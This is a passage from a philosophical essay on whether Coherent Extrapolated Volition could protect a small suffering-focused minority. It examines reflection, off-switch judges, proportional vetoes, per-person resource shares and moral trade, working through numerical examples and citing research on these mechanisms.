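MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection makes people's views converge so reliably. They compare reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. Much of today's agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. As people get all they need of these, they will have to decide what to use them for.

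The argument has separate versions for moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and for anti-realism, which denies this. If realism is true, the correct morality may strike most people as alien, and people who discover it may not want to act on it. Suppose it is a moral fact that no pleasure can make up for torture. Philosophers called externalists think a person can believe such a fact without being moved by it, just as people often believe they should give to charity but don't. The ninety-five might accept the fact and go on watching. Internalists think moral belief necessarily brings some motivation, but if so, people who enjoy the simulated worlds have a reason to avoid the argument that no pleasure can make up for torture.

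This objection has less force against CEV than against a society that reflects in the ordinary way. The ninety-five can't escape an argument by refusing to listen, because the machine works out what they would want if they had heard it. But Forethought's essay points out that some people would accept only limited reflection, which could never overturn their religion or their special concern for human beings. If the machine respected those limits, they could still avoid the argument. The externalist's difficulty would also remain, since a machine that satisfies wishes would have no basis for acting on a moral belief that nobody wishes to act on.

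If anti-realism is true, there is no correct morality for everyone to discover. People can still ask what an idealised version of themselves would prefer, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think ethics has too many "free parameters" for these idealised people to agree. A free parameter is a quantity or choice that facts and consistency don't determine. Their examples include which experiences are best and how to trade different goods against each other. Even two classical utilitarians could want very different futures if they disagreed about which experiences to produce.

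Their examples do not include the amount of happiness that makes up for a given amount of suffering, but this seems to be a free parameter of the same kind. Imagine three people who have corrected all their factual mistakes and whose views are perfectly consistent. Ada accepts one tormented mind for every two happy ones, Bashir requires a million happy ones, and Clara thinks no number is enough. If a future has a thousand happy minds for each tormented one, Bashir and Clara object. If it has a billion, only Clara objects. Knowing more or reasoning better need not change any of their views.

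But the five don't always need such exact agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, so small disagreements lose most of the value. A ban on torture for entertainment is much easier to agree on. Ada, Bashir and Clara could all support it without settling their ratios, as long as each cares about the victims. That leaves at most one free parameter, which is whether people on reflection would care about simulated minds.

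### How the procedure could decide the result

Extrapolation needs a procedure, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that choosing one introduces free parameters. Somebody must decide which arguments count as persuasive, how much weight to give first intuitions relative to simple theories, and how far a person may drift from their current beliefs. They suspect that many people would see their fully reflective selves as undesirably alien, citing an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A procedure that lets people reject such a self would keep most of them near their present views, while one that lets them drift further could turn the minority of five into a majority or eliminate it.

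The order of the steps could by itself determine the minority's size. Suppose that sixty of the ninety-five people in the majority would like to be calmer, and would also be horrified if they felt what the simulated victims feel. If the machine makes them calmer and then shows them the suffering, it doesn't trouble them. If it shows them the suffering first, they no longer want to be calm about it. They would approve of every step in either order when they came to it, but the minority would end up with five members in the first case and sixty-five in the second.

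Participants in the experiments of Caviola and colleagues judged, on average, that adding an extremely happy person to an empty world is about as good as adding an extremely unhappy one is bad. Someone who applied that judgement a thousand times, alternating between happy and unhappy people, would end up with a world of neutral value. But participants also thought that a world containing both needs a clear majority of happy people to be worth having. The researchers point out that the two judgements don't strictly contradict each other, because judging a change differs from judging a finished world. A procedure that favoured simple theories would still push people to give up one of them. They would keep their extra concern for suffering only if they gave up the judgement about adding people.

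People like Clara, who believe that nothing makes up for torture, have more to fear from demands for consistency. Making their preferences fit an ordinary utility function would remove that belief without anyone having persuaded them to give it up.

The answer also depends on whether the machine extrapolates people together or alone. Yudkowsky wanted people to influence one another as they grew, which would give the five a chance to persuade the rest. But a large group can also put pressure on a small one. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Mormon church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government. Its members conformed only outwardly at first, but most now sincerely disapprove of polygamy.

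The machine could ask people how they would like to reflect, but their answers depend on how much they have already reflected. Yudkowsky's 2004 rules suggest a more cautious approach. If a person could reach very different views by routes they would equally endorse, the prediction of what they want has a large spread, and the machine should give it less weight. If it ignored the sixty undecided viewers altogether, the five would face only thirty-five clear supporters of the simulated worlds. For those supporters to outweigh the five, each would need a stake of more than 5/35, or about 0.14, compared with about 0.053 when all ninety-five counted. Uncertainty about reflection would therefore help the five in this case, if the machine kept the rule about spread, which Yudkowsky later made optional.

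### The size of the minority before and after

In the American samples, people who give suffering some extra weight may well be a majority today. The group that gives it overriding weight is smaller, but the evidence doesn't show how large it is. Spears's 15% is the nearest thing to a measurement, but it concerns the decision to have a child and could include many people who would never use most of their influence to prevent suffering. A plausible guess for the share who would is 5%, but 1% or 0.1% is also plausible.

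The evidence doesn't settle whether reflection would enlarge or shrink the minority concerned about suffering. People who learned more about torture and the minds that undergo it might join the minority in large numbers, but people free to reshape their own feelings might leave it. A designer could not correct for this by choosing the procedure that gives the right number, because that number is part of what the procedure is supposed to determine.

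People are more likely to agree about the very worst futures. Althaus thought it plausible that many more possible futures would seem extremely bad to 99.5% of people than would seem extremely good to 99.5% of them. The five could expect nearly everyone's support against a future consisting mostly of torment, whatever the procedure. They have much less reason to expect that support against a future in which a few are tormented and everyone else is happy.

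## Would a veto protect the minority?

If only five people in a hundred object to a future in which a few minds are tormented, they need a way to stop it without persuading anyone else. A veto is the power to block an outcome but not to choose another. It would constrain the ninety-five less than having to obey the five, because they could still choose among the remaining futures. How much it would help the five depends on who holds it and what it covers. One person might be able to reject an entire future, or a group might be able to strike particular futures off a list.

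### One person with an off switch

The Last Judge is a person who looks at the future the machine predicts it will create and, before anything irrevocable begins, answers 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. Yudkowsky thought programmers could appoint one without taking over the world: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." A judge who could also ask for changes would be personally designing humanity's future.

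He had doubts even about the off switch, and asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a mistake if it led to that. He was certain that something in any good future would horrify people today, so he wanted a judge known for tolerance and broad-mindedness.

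Such a judge might not suit the five. Someone who is good at tolerating strange customs may tolerate the simulated worlds too. The judge could also be horrified by something the five want. If humanity's extrapolated wishes led to a world in which lions no longer killed zebras, a judge who loved wild nature might answer 0.

A judge who shares the minority's concern can still only answer 1 (approve) or 0 (reject). Suppose the machine would cure every disease and make nearly everyone happy, but would also let people keep the simulated worlds where torture happens. The judge can't approve the cures and reject the torture. A pluralist would probably answer 1, and someone who believes that nothing makes up for torture would answer 0.

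Answering 0 has its own risks. Yudkowsky wrote that people could always say no and humanity would be no worse off than before, but in the same essay he expected careless AI projects to destroy the Earth if nobody did better. On Arbital he suggests that the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, killing the judge so that the programmers learn nothing else about what the judge saw.

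If the project picked one judge at random, there would be a 5% chance that the judge was one of the five. With fourteen judges, any of whom could stop the machine, the chance that at least one shared their concern would rise to about 51%. But the other judges could also stop it over anything that horrified them.

### A check by the contributors

For the case in which 90% of people are selfish at the core, Arbital describes a more elaborate check, in which the people who contributed to the project take the judge's place. It has four steps:

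1. The machine works out what everyone's CEV would do.
2. It works out the CEV of the contributors alone, giving more weight to those who contributed more. The contributors' CEV can only approve or reject the result for everyone. If it approves, the machine goes ahead.
3. If it rejects the result, the machine extrapolates humanity again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would act without any concern for others if they had unchecked power. The contributors' CEV then approves or rejects this fallback.
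4. If it rejects the fallback as well, the machine shuts down safely and people think again.

Yudkowsky added rules to stop the contributors from rejecting an outcome to bargain for a better one. Their extrapolated selves must judge whether the outcome is too horrible to allow, without considering whether the fallback would suit them better. The machine also extrapolates everyone else as though there were no check, so that people don't adjust their wishes to get past it. He saw some poetic justice in the fallback, because people who would override everyone else if they could are in a poor position to complain when the contributors leave them out.

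The check could work in the case he designed it for, because he assumes the sponsors belong to the horrified 10%. It would do little for the five if most contributors resembled the ninety-five. A few engineers with suffering-focused values would face the coherence problem again inside the project, since the contributors' CEV also depends on agreement. Even contributors who dislike the cruelty might not find a mostly wonderful future with one cruel entertainment too horrible to allow.

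The fallback also depends on who counts as "others". If only humans count, the machine removes nothing and the simulated worlds continue, because the ninety-five treat their fellow humans well and would consult them before doing anything drastic. If simulated people count, the machine removes the indifference that allows those worlds to exist.

A strong negative utilitarian is a harder case. With unchecked power, she might painlessly end all life without asking anyone. Arbital's wording seems not to cover her, because she would be acting out of concern for others. But the argument about poetic justice applies to her as much as to a tyrant.

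### How much agreement should the machine need?

Suppose a machine acts only with the support of at least a share t of humanity. Any group larger than 1 − t can then veto its actions, and any group at least as large as t can use it against everyone else. A minority of 5% has a veto only if t is more than 95%.

A single agreement threshold can be too strict for one question and too lax for another. If the threshold is 99%, two people in a hundred who think death is good for us could deny everyone else a cure for ageing, yet ninety-nine people could still have the machine kill the hundredth. Raising or lowering the threshold improves one result only by worsening the other.

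Requiring unanimity would at least prevent the killing. But a machine that did only what every person would want on reflection might do almost nothing, and somebody else could then build a machine with fewer restrictions. Unless everyone agreed to stop the second machine, the first would have to let it take over.

Designers could require more agreement for harmful actions than for helpful ones, much as the 2004 version of CEV called for more caution about "yes" than about "no". They would then have to decide which actions were harmful, and people who think death is good for us would count a cure for ageing as harmful.

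### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

A threshold gives a group that is large enough a veto over everything, and a slightly smaller group no veto at all. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed giving every group a veto in proportion to its size. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, restate his rule. If n people must choose among m outcomes, a group T can block

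v(T) = ⌈m × |T| / n⌉ − 1

of them, where |T| is the number of people in the group and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A group blocks an outcome when its members can strike out that many outcomes, including the one they object to, and all prefer everything left on the list to the one they object to. The outcomes that no group can block make up the "veto core", and Moulin proved that there is always at least one.

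Ianovski and Kondratev give the example of 100 people and three options. Sixty people rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*, and the other forty rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. A majority vote would choose *a*, which the forty like least. Under Moulin's rule, the forty can block ⌈1.2⌉ − 1 = 1 option, so they block *a*. Everyone prefers *b* to *c*, so the whole group blocks *c*, and only *b* remains. Ianovski and Kondratev don't claim that this is always the right result. If the options are presidents, 60% of the public might constantly challenge whatever *b* tried to do. But if the options are ways to settle an armed conflict, choosing *a* is unlikely to end the violence.

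With 100 possible futures, five people in a hundred can block ⌈5⌉ − 1 = 4 of them. If exactly four futures contain the simulated worlds and the five people rank those four last, the machine can't choose any of them, however much the other ninety-five enjoy the worlds. The five would not have this guarantee if the machine added up everyone's stakes instead.

Subtracting one in the formula ensures that something survives. Suppose the hundred people formed twenty groups of five. With four vetoes per group, they could block at most 80 futures, but with five they could block all 100. Strengthening the rule even slightly can leave nothing. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) describes a version in which the members of a group don't have to agree on which options are better than the one they block. If one person ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c* and another ranks them *c*,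 *b*, *a*, each blocks the other's favourite. Together they also block *b*, because each prefers a different option to it, so no option survives.

Moulin's rule avoids this by requiring a group to agree on which futures to block, which is a problem for people with suffering-focused values. With 100 people and 100 futures, one person alone can block ⌈1⌉ − 1 = 0 futures. In a group of five, if one person is most worried about wild animals, another about painful experiments and the rest about simulated people, they might not agree on which futures are worst and could block nothing.

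### Counting futures

In an election, the outcomes are the candidates, but nobody knows how many possible futures there are. These calculations from Moulin's formula show that the number matters a great deal to the five.

| Futures on the list | The five's share, before rounding | Futures the five can block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 21 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 4 |
| 101 | 5.05 | 5 |
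| 1,000 | 50 | 49 |

If the only choice is whether to allow the simulated worlds, there are two outcomes and the five have no veto. Small changes can also greatly change the result for everyone. In another of Ianovski and Kondratev's examples, four voters choosing among five options block all but one option. When a fifth voter joins, no voter can block an option alone, and four of the five options survive.

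The way designers describe the same futures can make just as much difference. Suppose four of the 100 futures again contain the simulated worlds, but the designers list ten versions of each of those four, with different plots for the entertainment. The list now has 136 futures, 40 of them with simulated worlds, and the five can block only 6, which leaves 34. If the designers instead list ten versions of each of the 96 harmless futures, the total is 964 and the five can block 48, enough to stop all four futures with simulated worlds and 44 others.

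The five can also lose if the options include futures they consider even worse. *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (2025) gives an example in which a group would have won, but it uses its influence to veto a candidate nobody supports, and a rival group's favourite is elected instead. Something similar happens under Moulin's rule if the designers add ten futures of vast torture to the original 100. The five now have five vetoes, but they consider all ten new futures worse than the simulated worlds, so the simulated worlds are no longer among their worst five. Designers could avoid this by removing futures that nobody wants before counting.

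### Weighing futures instead of counting them

Giving each future a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, solves the problem of different versions. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) adapt Moulin's rule in this way to help AI systems choose statements that people on different sides of an issue could accept. Five people in a hundred could then block a future if the futures they all prefer to it made up more than 95% of the total weight. Splitting a future into ten versions also splits its weight, so it neither strengthens nor weakens their veto.

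But somebody has to choose the weights. Chooi and colleagues suggest that a language model's output might be neutral enough, with each statement weighted by how often the model produces it. They imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and occasionally insults a minority. Because the insults are rare, the minority can block them. They also suggest drawing people at random and weighting each statement by how often someone would propose it.

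The second suggestion would work very badly for the five if it were applied to futures. Nearly all the ninety-five enjoy the simulated worlds a little, so nearly all might include them in the futures they proposed. Those futures would have about 95% of the weight, and the five could block less than 5%. A proportional veto protects minorities well against things that few people would propose, but it may not protect the victims at all, because so many people enjoy the simulated worlds.

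Chooi and colleagues also consider weighting outcomes by how much everyone likes them in total, so that blocking a more popular outcome takes a larger group. This brings back the difficulty of adding up wishes, since many small pleasures could give the simulated worlds so much weight that the five can't block them.

One experiment tested voting rules on statements about six political topics, with a language model playing 100 voters of varied backgrounds. Each rule used only 20 voters and 20 statements. The score was the smallest share of voters that had to be subtracted from every group's size so that no group could block the chosen statement, so lower is better. On abortion, a veto-based rule averaged 0.0008. Plurality voting, in which the statement with the most first choices wins, averaged 0.0865, which was worse than picking a statement at random. The results suggest that a small sample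 can be enough to find a statement no sizeable group would block. But the voters were simulated, and they judged statements rather than futures in which somebody might be tortured.

### Blocking only what one finds unacceptable

Someone who merely likes one future less than the alternatives may have no good reason to block it. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies rules for deciding what a society should accept, including which outputs to allow from an AI system. In its version of the proportional veto, people rank the options and report which ones they find acceptable. Nobody can help block an option they find acceptable.

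They tried their rules on 319 sets of four AI-written answers to ethical prompts. People had ranked the answers and marked some as unacceptable. In 50 sets, allowing every answer that a majority accepted would have let through at least one that a minority could block under the proportional rule. But in 52 sets, the proportional rule let through an answer that fewer than half of the people accepted. The proportional rule prevents the worst harm to a united group, but it doesn't ensure that an option has much support.

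Dong and colleagues prefer a rule that also requires majority support and measures a group's blocking power against the number of people who accept the option. Under this rule, the five can block 5 futures in 100 instead of 4 if ninety-five people accept the simulated worlds, and 8 if only sixty do. The five can therefore block more futures if indifferent people don't count as accepting the worlds. But indifferent people probably would count as accepting them, because someone who doesn't care about the victims has no reason to call the entertainment unacceptable.

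*Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes a family of veto rules, with a setting that trades the majority's power against the minority's protection. Moulin's rule is at one end. Researchers have applied it to choosing sites for wind farms, managing spent nuclear fuel and training AI models on data held by many parties. In CEV, somebody would have to choose the setting before the machine could be used to find out which setting humanity would want.

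### If every minority has a veto

The five can't reasonably claim a veto just because they feel strongly, since other minorities feel strongly too. One group may think a world without their religion is the worst possible outcome, and another may feel the same about a world in which people live forever or marry whomever they like. Yudkowsky's question to Christian Rovner, about living under a right that only a small minority recognised, rests on this objection. The five might ask how their veto would differ from one held by the people of 1800 who were horrified by interracial marriage.

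They could answer that they are protecting victims, not imposing a way of life, but a group that wants to save souls from hell would say the same. Thomas Cederborg's proposal about wishes that concern a particular person would limit each veto to matters that affect its holder, which would keep such groups out of other people's lives. It wouldn't help the simulated people, who have no veto and whose suffering doesn't affect the five directly.

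The proportional veto is a better answer because it can treat all these groups alike. If 70 of the 100 futures contain a cure for ageing, five people who oppose the cure can block only 4 of them. If 70 futures contained torture, the five who oppose it could also block only 4. Each group can block a few futures that it finds intolerable, but no group can impose a demand that would rule out many.

This also limits people who would rather have no world than one with any suffering. If each person had an unlimited veto, a single strong negative utilitarian might block everything the machine could do. Whether she would want to depends on what would happen if she did. She would prefer an empty universe to Thomas Hurka's happy world with one toothache, but she would think Hurka's world much better than the present one. She should therefore allow Hurka's world if the present world would otherwise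 continue, but block it if everyone would otherwise soon die painlessly.

### Holdouts and the default

Anyone with a veto can demand concessions in return for not using it, and the worse the default is for everyone else, the more they can demand. Suppose the machine's plan is worth 100 to each of ninety-nine people, and they get 0 if nobody runs the machine. The hundredth person could threaten to block the plan unless each of the others gave up 99, and the others would still be slightly better off agreeing. If life without the machine were worth 90 to each of them, each would give up at most 10.

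CEV has some protection against bluffing that an ordinary election lacks. Dong and colleagues assume that voters report their preferences truthfully, and Ianovski and Kondratev show that some voters can gain by misreporting under Moulin's rule. A machine that extrapolates people's wishes from their minds doesn't have to rely on what they report, so it could ignore threats that people make only to gain an advantage, much as Arbital's contributor check excludes strategic reasons for rejecting an outcome. But it could not dismiss a holdout who sincerely preferred the default.

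A limited veto also gives a holdout less bargaining power. Someone who can block four futures in a hundred can't demand much if several of the remaining futures are nearly as good. This also limits the five, who might have hoped to trade their veto for help with other kinds of suffering.

Whether a veto helps the victims also depends on what happens if the machine does nothing. The power to block the machine's actions does not help wild animals, or simulated people whose worlds run without the machine's help, because they need the machine to act.

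A veto over a list of outcomes avoids this problem if inaction is on the list. In Dennis Mueller's procedure, described by Ianovski and Kondratev, the list contains one proposal from each voter plus the status quo. The voters then take turns striking out the option they like least, so one of them could strike out the status quo. Similarly, the five might block a future in which the machine does nothing about torture. But if the list contained more than a few such futures, they might not be able to block them all.

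### A veto over extreme suffering only

Designers could also limit the veto by subject. The five could block any future with extreme, involuntary suffering, however many such futures there were, but nothing else. They could not use the veto to prevent toothaches, and people who oppose a cure for ageing could not use it at all.

A veto differs from a built-in ban because its holders can decline to use it. If a definition of extreme suffering included childbirth, the five could let childbirth continue. But someone would have to decide how many of them must agree to block a future. If one is enough, the strictest of them controls the veto. If all five must agree, a single member who turns out to enjoy the simulated worlds can prevent its use.

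A veto over all extreme, involuntary suffering would let the five insist that the machine either transform nature or get rid of it, because some wild animals die in agony without consenting to it. Designers could restrict the veto to suffering that somebody causes deliberately, but that might not cover the simulated worlds, where suffering may be a side effect of making the characters realistic. If the designers include side effects as well, they have to decide whether someone who protects a wilderness causes the suffering of the animals in it.

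It isn't clear who should write the definition. Yudkowsky guessed that he would get at least three rights in ten wrong, and at that rate programmers writing a single right would have about a 30% chance of error. If the five wrote the definition, they might sincerely come to regard ordinary distress as extreme. If the ninety-five wrote it, they could exclude simulated minds and keep their entertainment. If extrapolated humanity wrote it, the selfish 90% described on Arbital would make it permit slavery.

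The victims' own preferences might provide a better test. Suffering could count as extreme if the victim would give up everything else it values to make it stop, and as involuntary if the victim would refuse it when fully informed. A sufficiently capable machine could treat both as questions of fact, so neither the five nor the ninety-five would control the answer. But the test would work badly for an insect, which may not value anything else, and the ninety-five could get around it by creating minds that willingly accept torture. It would also give beings outside the extrapolation base some influence over the future, which Yudkowsky chose not to do. The designers would have to overrule him and make the veto permanent, since a large enough majority could otherwise vote to abolish it.

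## Would a proportional share of resources protect the minority?

With a veto, everyone still shares one future and disputes what it may contain. Designers could avoid many of these disputes by dividing the future up. For example, the machine could give each of a hundred people one unit of everything it can provide, such as land, energy and computing power, and follow that person's extrapolated volition within it. The five would control five units, and nobody could outvote them there. But the simulated worlds would be in the other ninety-five units, which the five would not control.

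### A utopia for each person

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024), posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a plan of this kind. Each person controls a separate place, and an AI advocate arranges it to suit that person's extrapolated volition. People who want to live together can pool their resources. A few baseline rules apply everywhere. One is "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it", and others stop people from using their utopias as weapons. Roko argued that most human conflicts come from living close together. People rarely start a vendetta against someone on another continent, so keeping them apart should leave little work for the police.

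A proportional share suits people whose wishes concern their own lives. Someone who wants a volcano lair can have one, and a neighbour who dislikes volcanoes need never see it. But the five people in the minority mainly care about what happens to other minds, wherever those minds are. Suppose each of the hundred units of resources would otherwise produce one unit of suffering. Even with complete control of their share, the five could only reduce the total from 100 to 95, by leaving their own units empty.

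Roko expected people to haggle over what rights they have in one another's utopias, and admitted he had no fully satisfactory answer. The rule against unwanted torture would protect the five far more than their share of resources would, provided it covers minds that people create. In a comment on Roko's post, Thomas Cederborg read the plan as requiring that created minds enthusiastically consent to being created and that nobody tortures them. He pointed out that a clever AI could get around both requirements by designing a mind that thinks it has a duty to exist and then suffers horribly from causes inside itself.

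Roko granted that there is no neat boundary here, and suggested requiring informed consent, perhaps backed by a test of how much of a mind's existence is miserable. A mind that is happy for ninety-nine hours and in agony for one might pass such a test, but people who believe that nothing makes up for torture could not accept that. Wild animals are a harder case, because nobody can ask a fawn for its consent before it is born. The baseline rules might also come from an AI-assisted negotiation when the system starts. The five would then have to win the argument about simulated minds before anyone received a share.

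Roko also suggested letting anyone stop a computation in someone else's utopia by giving up as many resources as it uses. The system would then destroy both amounts. If the simulated worlds use only 2 of the ninety-five's units, the five could end them by giving up 2 of their own, however much suffering those worlds contain. But if the suffering is spread evenly across the ninety-five's units, the five would run out after stopping the computation on 5 of them, and 90 would remain. Cederborg objected that ten people with modest needs could, with almost no sacrifice, use this mechanism to kill nine people they disliked. Roko hoped that the prospect of losing resources would give both sides strong reasons to negotiate instead.

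### A hatch that opens one way

Designers who start by giving each person a separate share may be unable to reverse that choice later. Yudkowsky called the step from a collective procedure to an individual one "a one-way hatch", because separate volitions cannot jointly revise the rules that divide them. The programmers would therefore have to get those rules right "until the end of time, on the very first try".

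Yudkowsky used the example of a six-month-old infant, whose own mind contains no plan to become an adult. That plan is in its parents' minds and its genes. A machine that followed only the infant's own extrapolated volition might turn it into a strange super-infant, and its grieving parents would have no say. Yudkowsky asked critics who feared a tyranny of the majority whether they were sure they didn't want one here, since the 95% would insist on rescuing the child. He acknowledged that he might later be among the 5% whose philosophy led to pure libertarianism, and would then have thrown away his one chance to free humanity.

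The five resemble the parents in Yudkowsky's example, because they too care about minds in a domain they don't control. But nearly everyone in that example shares the parents' concern. A collective procedure lets the five protect simulated people only if their view prevails.

The one-way claim may be slightly too strong, because people with separate shares could still form a collective by contract. But all of them would have to sign. If ninety-nine people came to regret the simulated worlds, the hundredth could refuse and keep his running forever. The same problem arises if a collective procedure comes first and later hands out shares. Humanity may be unable to protect simulated minds once it has divided the future, so the five should want those protections in place before anyone receives a share.

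### Trading across moral views

If the five can't control the other ninety-five units, they can try to trade for changes in how others use them. A moral trade is an exchange that makes the outcome better by the moral views of each party. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer in the meat industry. Paul gives 10% of his income to help the world's poor, and thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. For a small inconvenience, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year sent to people in need, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering for a modest sum.

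People can trade even when they want opposite things. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead. Under a scheme like Roko's, a member of the five and a lover of wilderness could likewise agree not to spend a unit each opposing each other over wild animals. They could spend both units on something they both value, although the animals would gain nothing from this.

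Ord's own definition of moral trade is broader. It includes any trade made possible by differences in moral views, so it would count if Victoria paid a stranger to become a vegetarian. He calls this a "mixed" trade, because only one side thinks the world is morally better for it. A deal with the ninety-five would probably be mixed too, since they have no moral objection to their entertainment and would agree for the payment. Ord thought moral trade could greatly reduce acts that bring people little benefit but that others consider terrible, and the simulated worlds fit that description well.

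Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups with different values may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for total control, and that people who want to reduce suffering could be among those who gain. For example, if the five have a 5% chance of winning total control and ending all the suffering, the average outcome is 95 units of suffering, the same as if they take their share and leave it empty. Any deal that is certain to remove more than 5 units is better for them on average.

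MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their essay for Forethought, expect that the gains from moral trade could be enormous. They give the analogy of a rich collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth because hardly anyone else wants them as much. Similarly, if most people care little about digital minds but could improve those minds' welfare with few resources, a minority that cares a lot could pay the majority to do it.

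### What five units can buy

An invented example shows how large the gains might be. The majority holds 95 units of resources and the minority holds 5. Each unit the majority uses produces one unit of output (whatever the majority wants) and, as a side effect, one unit of suffering. The minority's units produce no suffering. A reform, perhaps replacing conscious characters with ones that only behave as if they feel pain, would prevent 90% of the suffering but reduce output by 2%.

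Without a trade, the majority has an output of 95, and there are 95 units of suffering. If the minority gives the majority 3 units in exchange for the reform, the majority has 98 units, and its output rises to 98 × 0.98 = 96.04, so it gains from the trade. Suffering falls to 98 × 0.1 = 9.8, and the minority still has 2 units to use as it likes.

The majority would not lose by accepting as little as 1.94 units from the minority, since (95 + 1.94) × 0.98 is about 95. At that rate, each unit the minority gives the majority removes about 44 units of suffering, compared with one for each unit it leaves empty. Bargaining determines how much the minority gives, between 1.94 and 5 units, but this hardly matters to the victims because suffering ends up close to 10 either way.

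If a smaller minority holds 1 unit and the majority holds 99, the minority can't fund the whole reform, which requires at least 2.02 units. It can fund the reform on only half of the resources, which leaves 55 units of suffering instead of 99. In this model, a minority can fund the whole reform only if its share of the resources is at least as large as the share of output lost to the reform.

| Minority's share of resources | Output the reform costs | How much of the reform the minority can buy | Suffering without a trade | Suffering if the minority spends everything |
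|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | All | 95 | 10 |
| 5% | 10% | Half | 95 | 55 |
| 1% | 2% | Half | 99 | 55 |
| 0.1% | 2% | A twentieth | 99.9 | 95.5 |

Adding up stakes gives a different result. If each of the five cares about nothing else and each of the ninety-five would lose 2% of what matters to them, the five win by 5 to 1.9 and give up nothing in return. One person against ninety-nine loses by 1 to 1.98 and gets no reform, whereas a trade would get them half of it. So a minority large enough to win by adding up stakes would give up more by trading, but a smaller one would get some reform only by trading.

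The table assumes that the minority will spend everything. Even the minimum price is 39% of what the five own. Someone who also wants a home, children and a few centuries of scholarship may not pay that much, and may hope that the other four will pay instead. To deal with this, the five could sign a contract under which each pays only if the rest do.

It also assumes that the majority always wants more. If the ninety-five already had everything they could use, an offer of more resources would be worthless to them. They would also lose nothing they valued by agreeing to the reform, though, so even faint sympathy for the victims might be enough. But once people are very rich, their only unmet wishes may be ones with no natural limit, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people might be easier to satisfy if they bargained before becoming that rich.

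### What could spoil the deal

The example's largest assumption is that the reform causes a loss of only 2%. Someone who watches the simulated worlds for the plot may lose almost nothing if the characters stop feeling pain, but someone who loves wilderness and wants real predators and prey has no such substitute. The five would have to offer something else that the wilderness lover values as much as the entire wilderness. This might sometimes be possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that groups may value different places, and that some may want to preserve especially beautiful parts of the cosmos. A person who mainly wants unspoilt scenery could accept many lifeless planets in exchange for one living one.

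MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much smaller gains from trade when both sides have a particular use for every bit of matter and always want more. Similar values don't necessarily help. They imagine Annie and Bob, who both think worship matters most but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Annie and Bob have less to offer each other than either could offer Claudia. Likewise, people who want to fill every galaxy with the most intense happiness possible, whatever suffering comes with it, may be among the hardest for the five to trade with, even though both groups care about how minds feel.

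Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade, and divides it into two problems. One is factual trust, which concerns whether people keep their promises. For example, Paul could eat steak when Victoria isn't looking. They could check on each other every year and end the deal if one of them cheats, or put money in escrow and lose it if they break the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligence could make contracts "iron-clad", which would largely solve this problem.

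Somebody would still have to look inside the ninety-five's domains. Roko suggested a "cosmic block" that would let people hide their utopias from others except for specified tests, perhaps including one for torture. The five would have to make sure the tests covered whatever they had given up resources to prevent.

Counterfactual trust concerns what people would have done without the deal. Victoria must trust that Paul was not about to become a vegetarian anyway, and even Paul can't be certain of that. Ord thinks contract law can't help with this. A machine that extrapolates volitions might do much better, since its central task is to predict what people would want under other circumstances. It could warn the five not to compensate people who would soon have lost interest in the simulated worlds anyway.

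The same prediction would help with a worse problem. Ord notes that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He doubts this could make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if the offers did more harm than good. That is true, but the five would then have lost their best way to reduce suffering. If the machine based every payment on its prediction of what the seller would have done if there were no buyers, nobody would gain by starting something cruel in order to be paid to stop.

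Outright threats work the same way. In another of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he does, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without her. People with suffering-focused values are easy to threaten, because creating suffering may take few resources and they care so much about it. If the ninety-five could credibly threaten to make their worlds ten times worse, they could demand all 5 of the minority's units instead of 1.94.

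Roko wanted to forbid threats altogether, and pointed out that most countries punish extortionists by taking away far more than they could have gained. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevents threats, or that such a system would last. They also say there is little public research on the problem, partly because writing about threats might encourage them.

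Even honest trades can harm people who take no part in them. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a future in which people with ordinary moral views turn the Milky Way into their utopia, while total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of well-being, take every other galaxy they can reach. Both groups get nearly everything they want. But if one mind in a million in the utilitarians' galaxies lives in torment, the trade could be a disaster in the eyes of a minority concerned about suffering. Ord accepts that moral trades can make things worse by outsiders' standards, but thinks this is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part. That is less reassuring for a minority with only 5% of the resources, since most trades would take place between other people.

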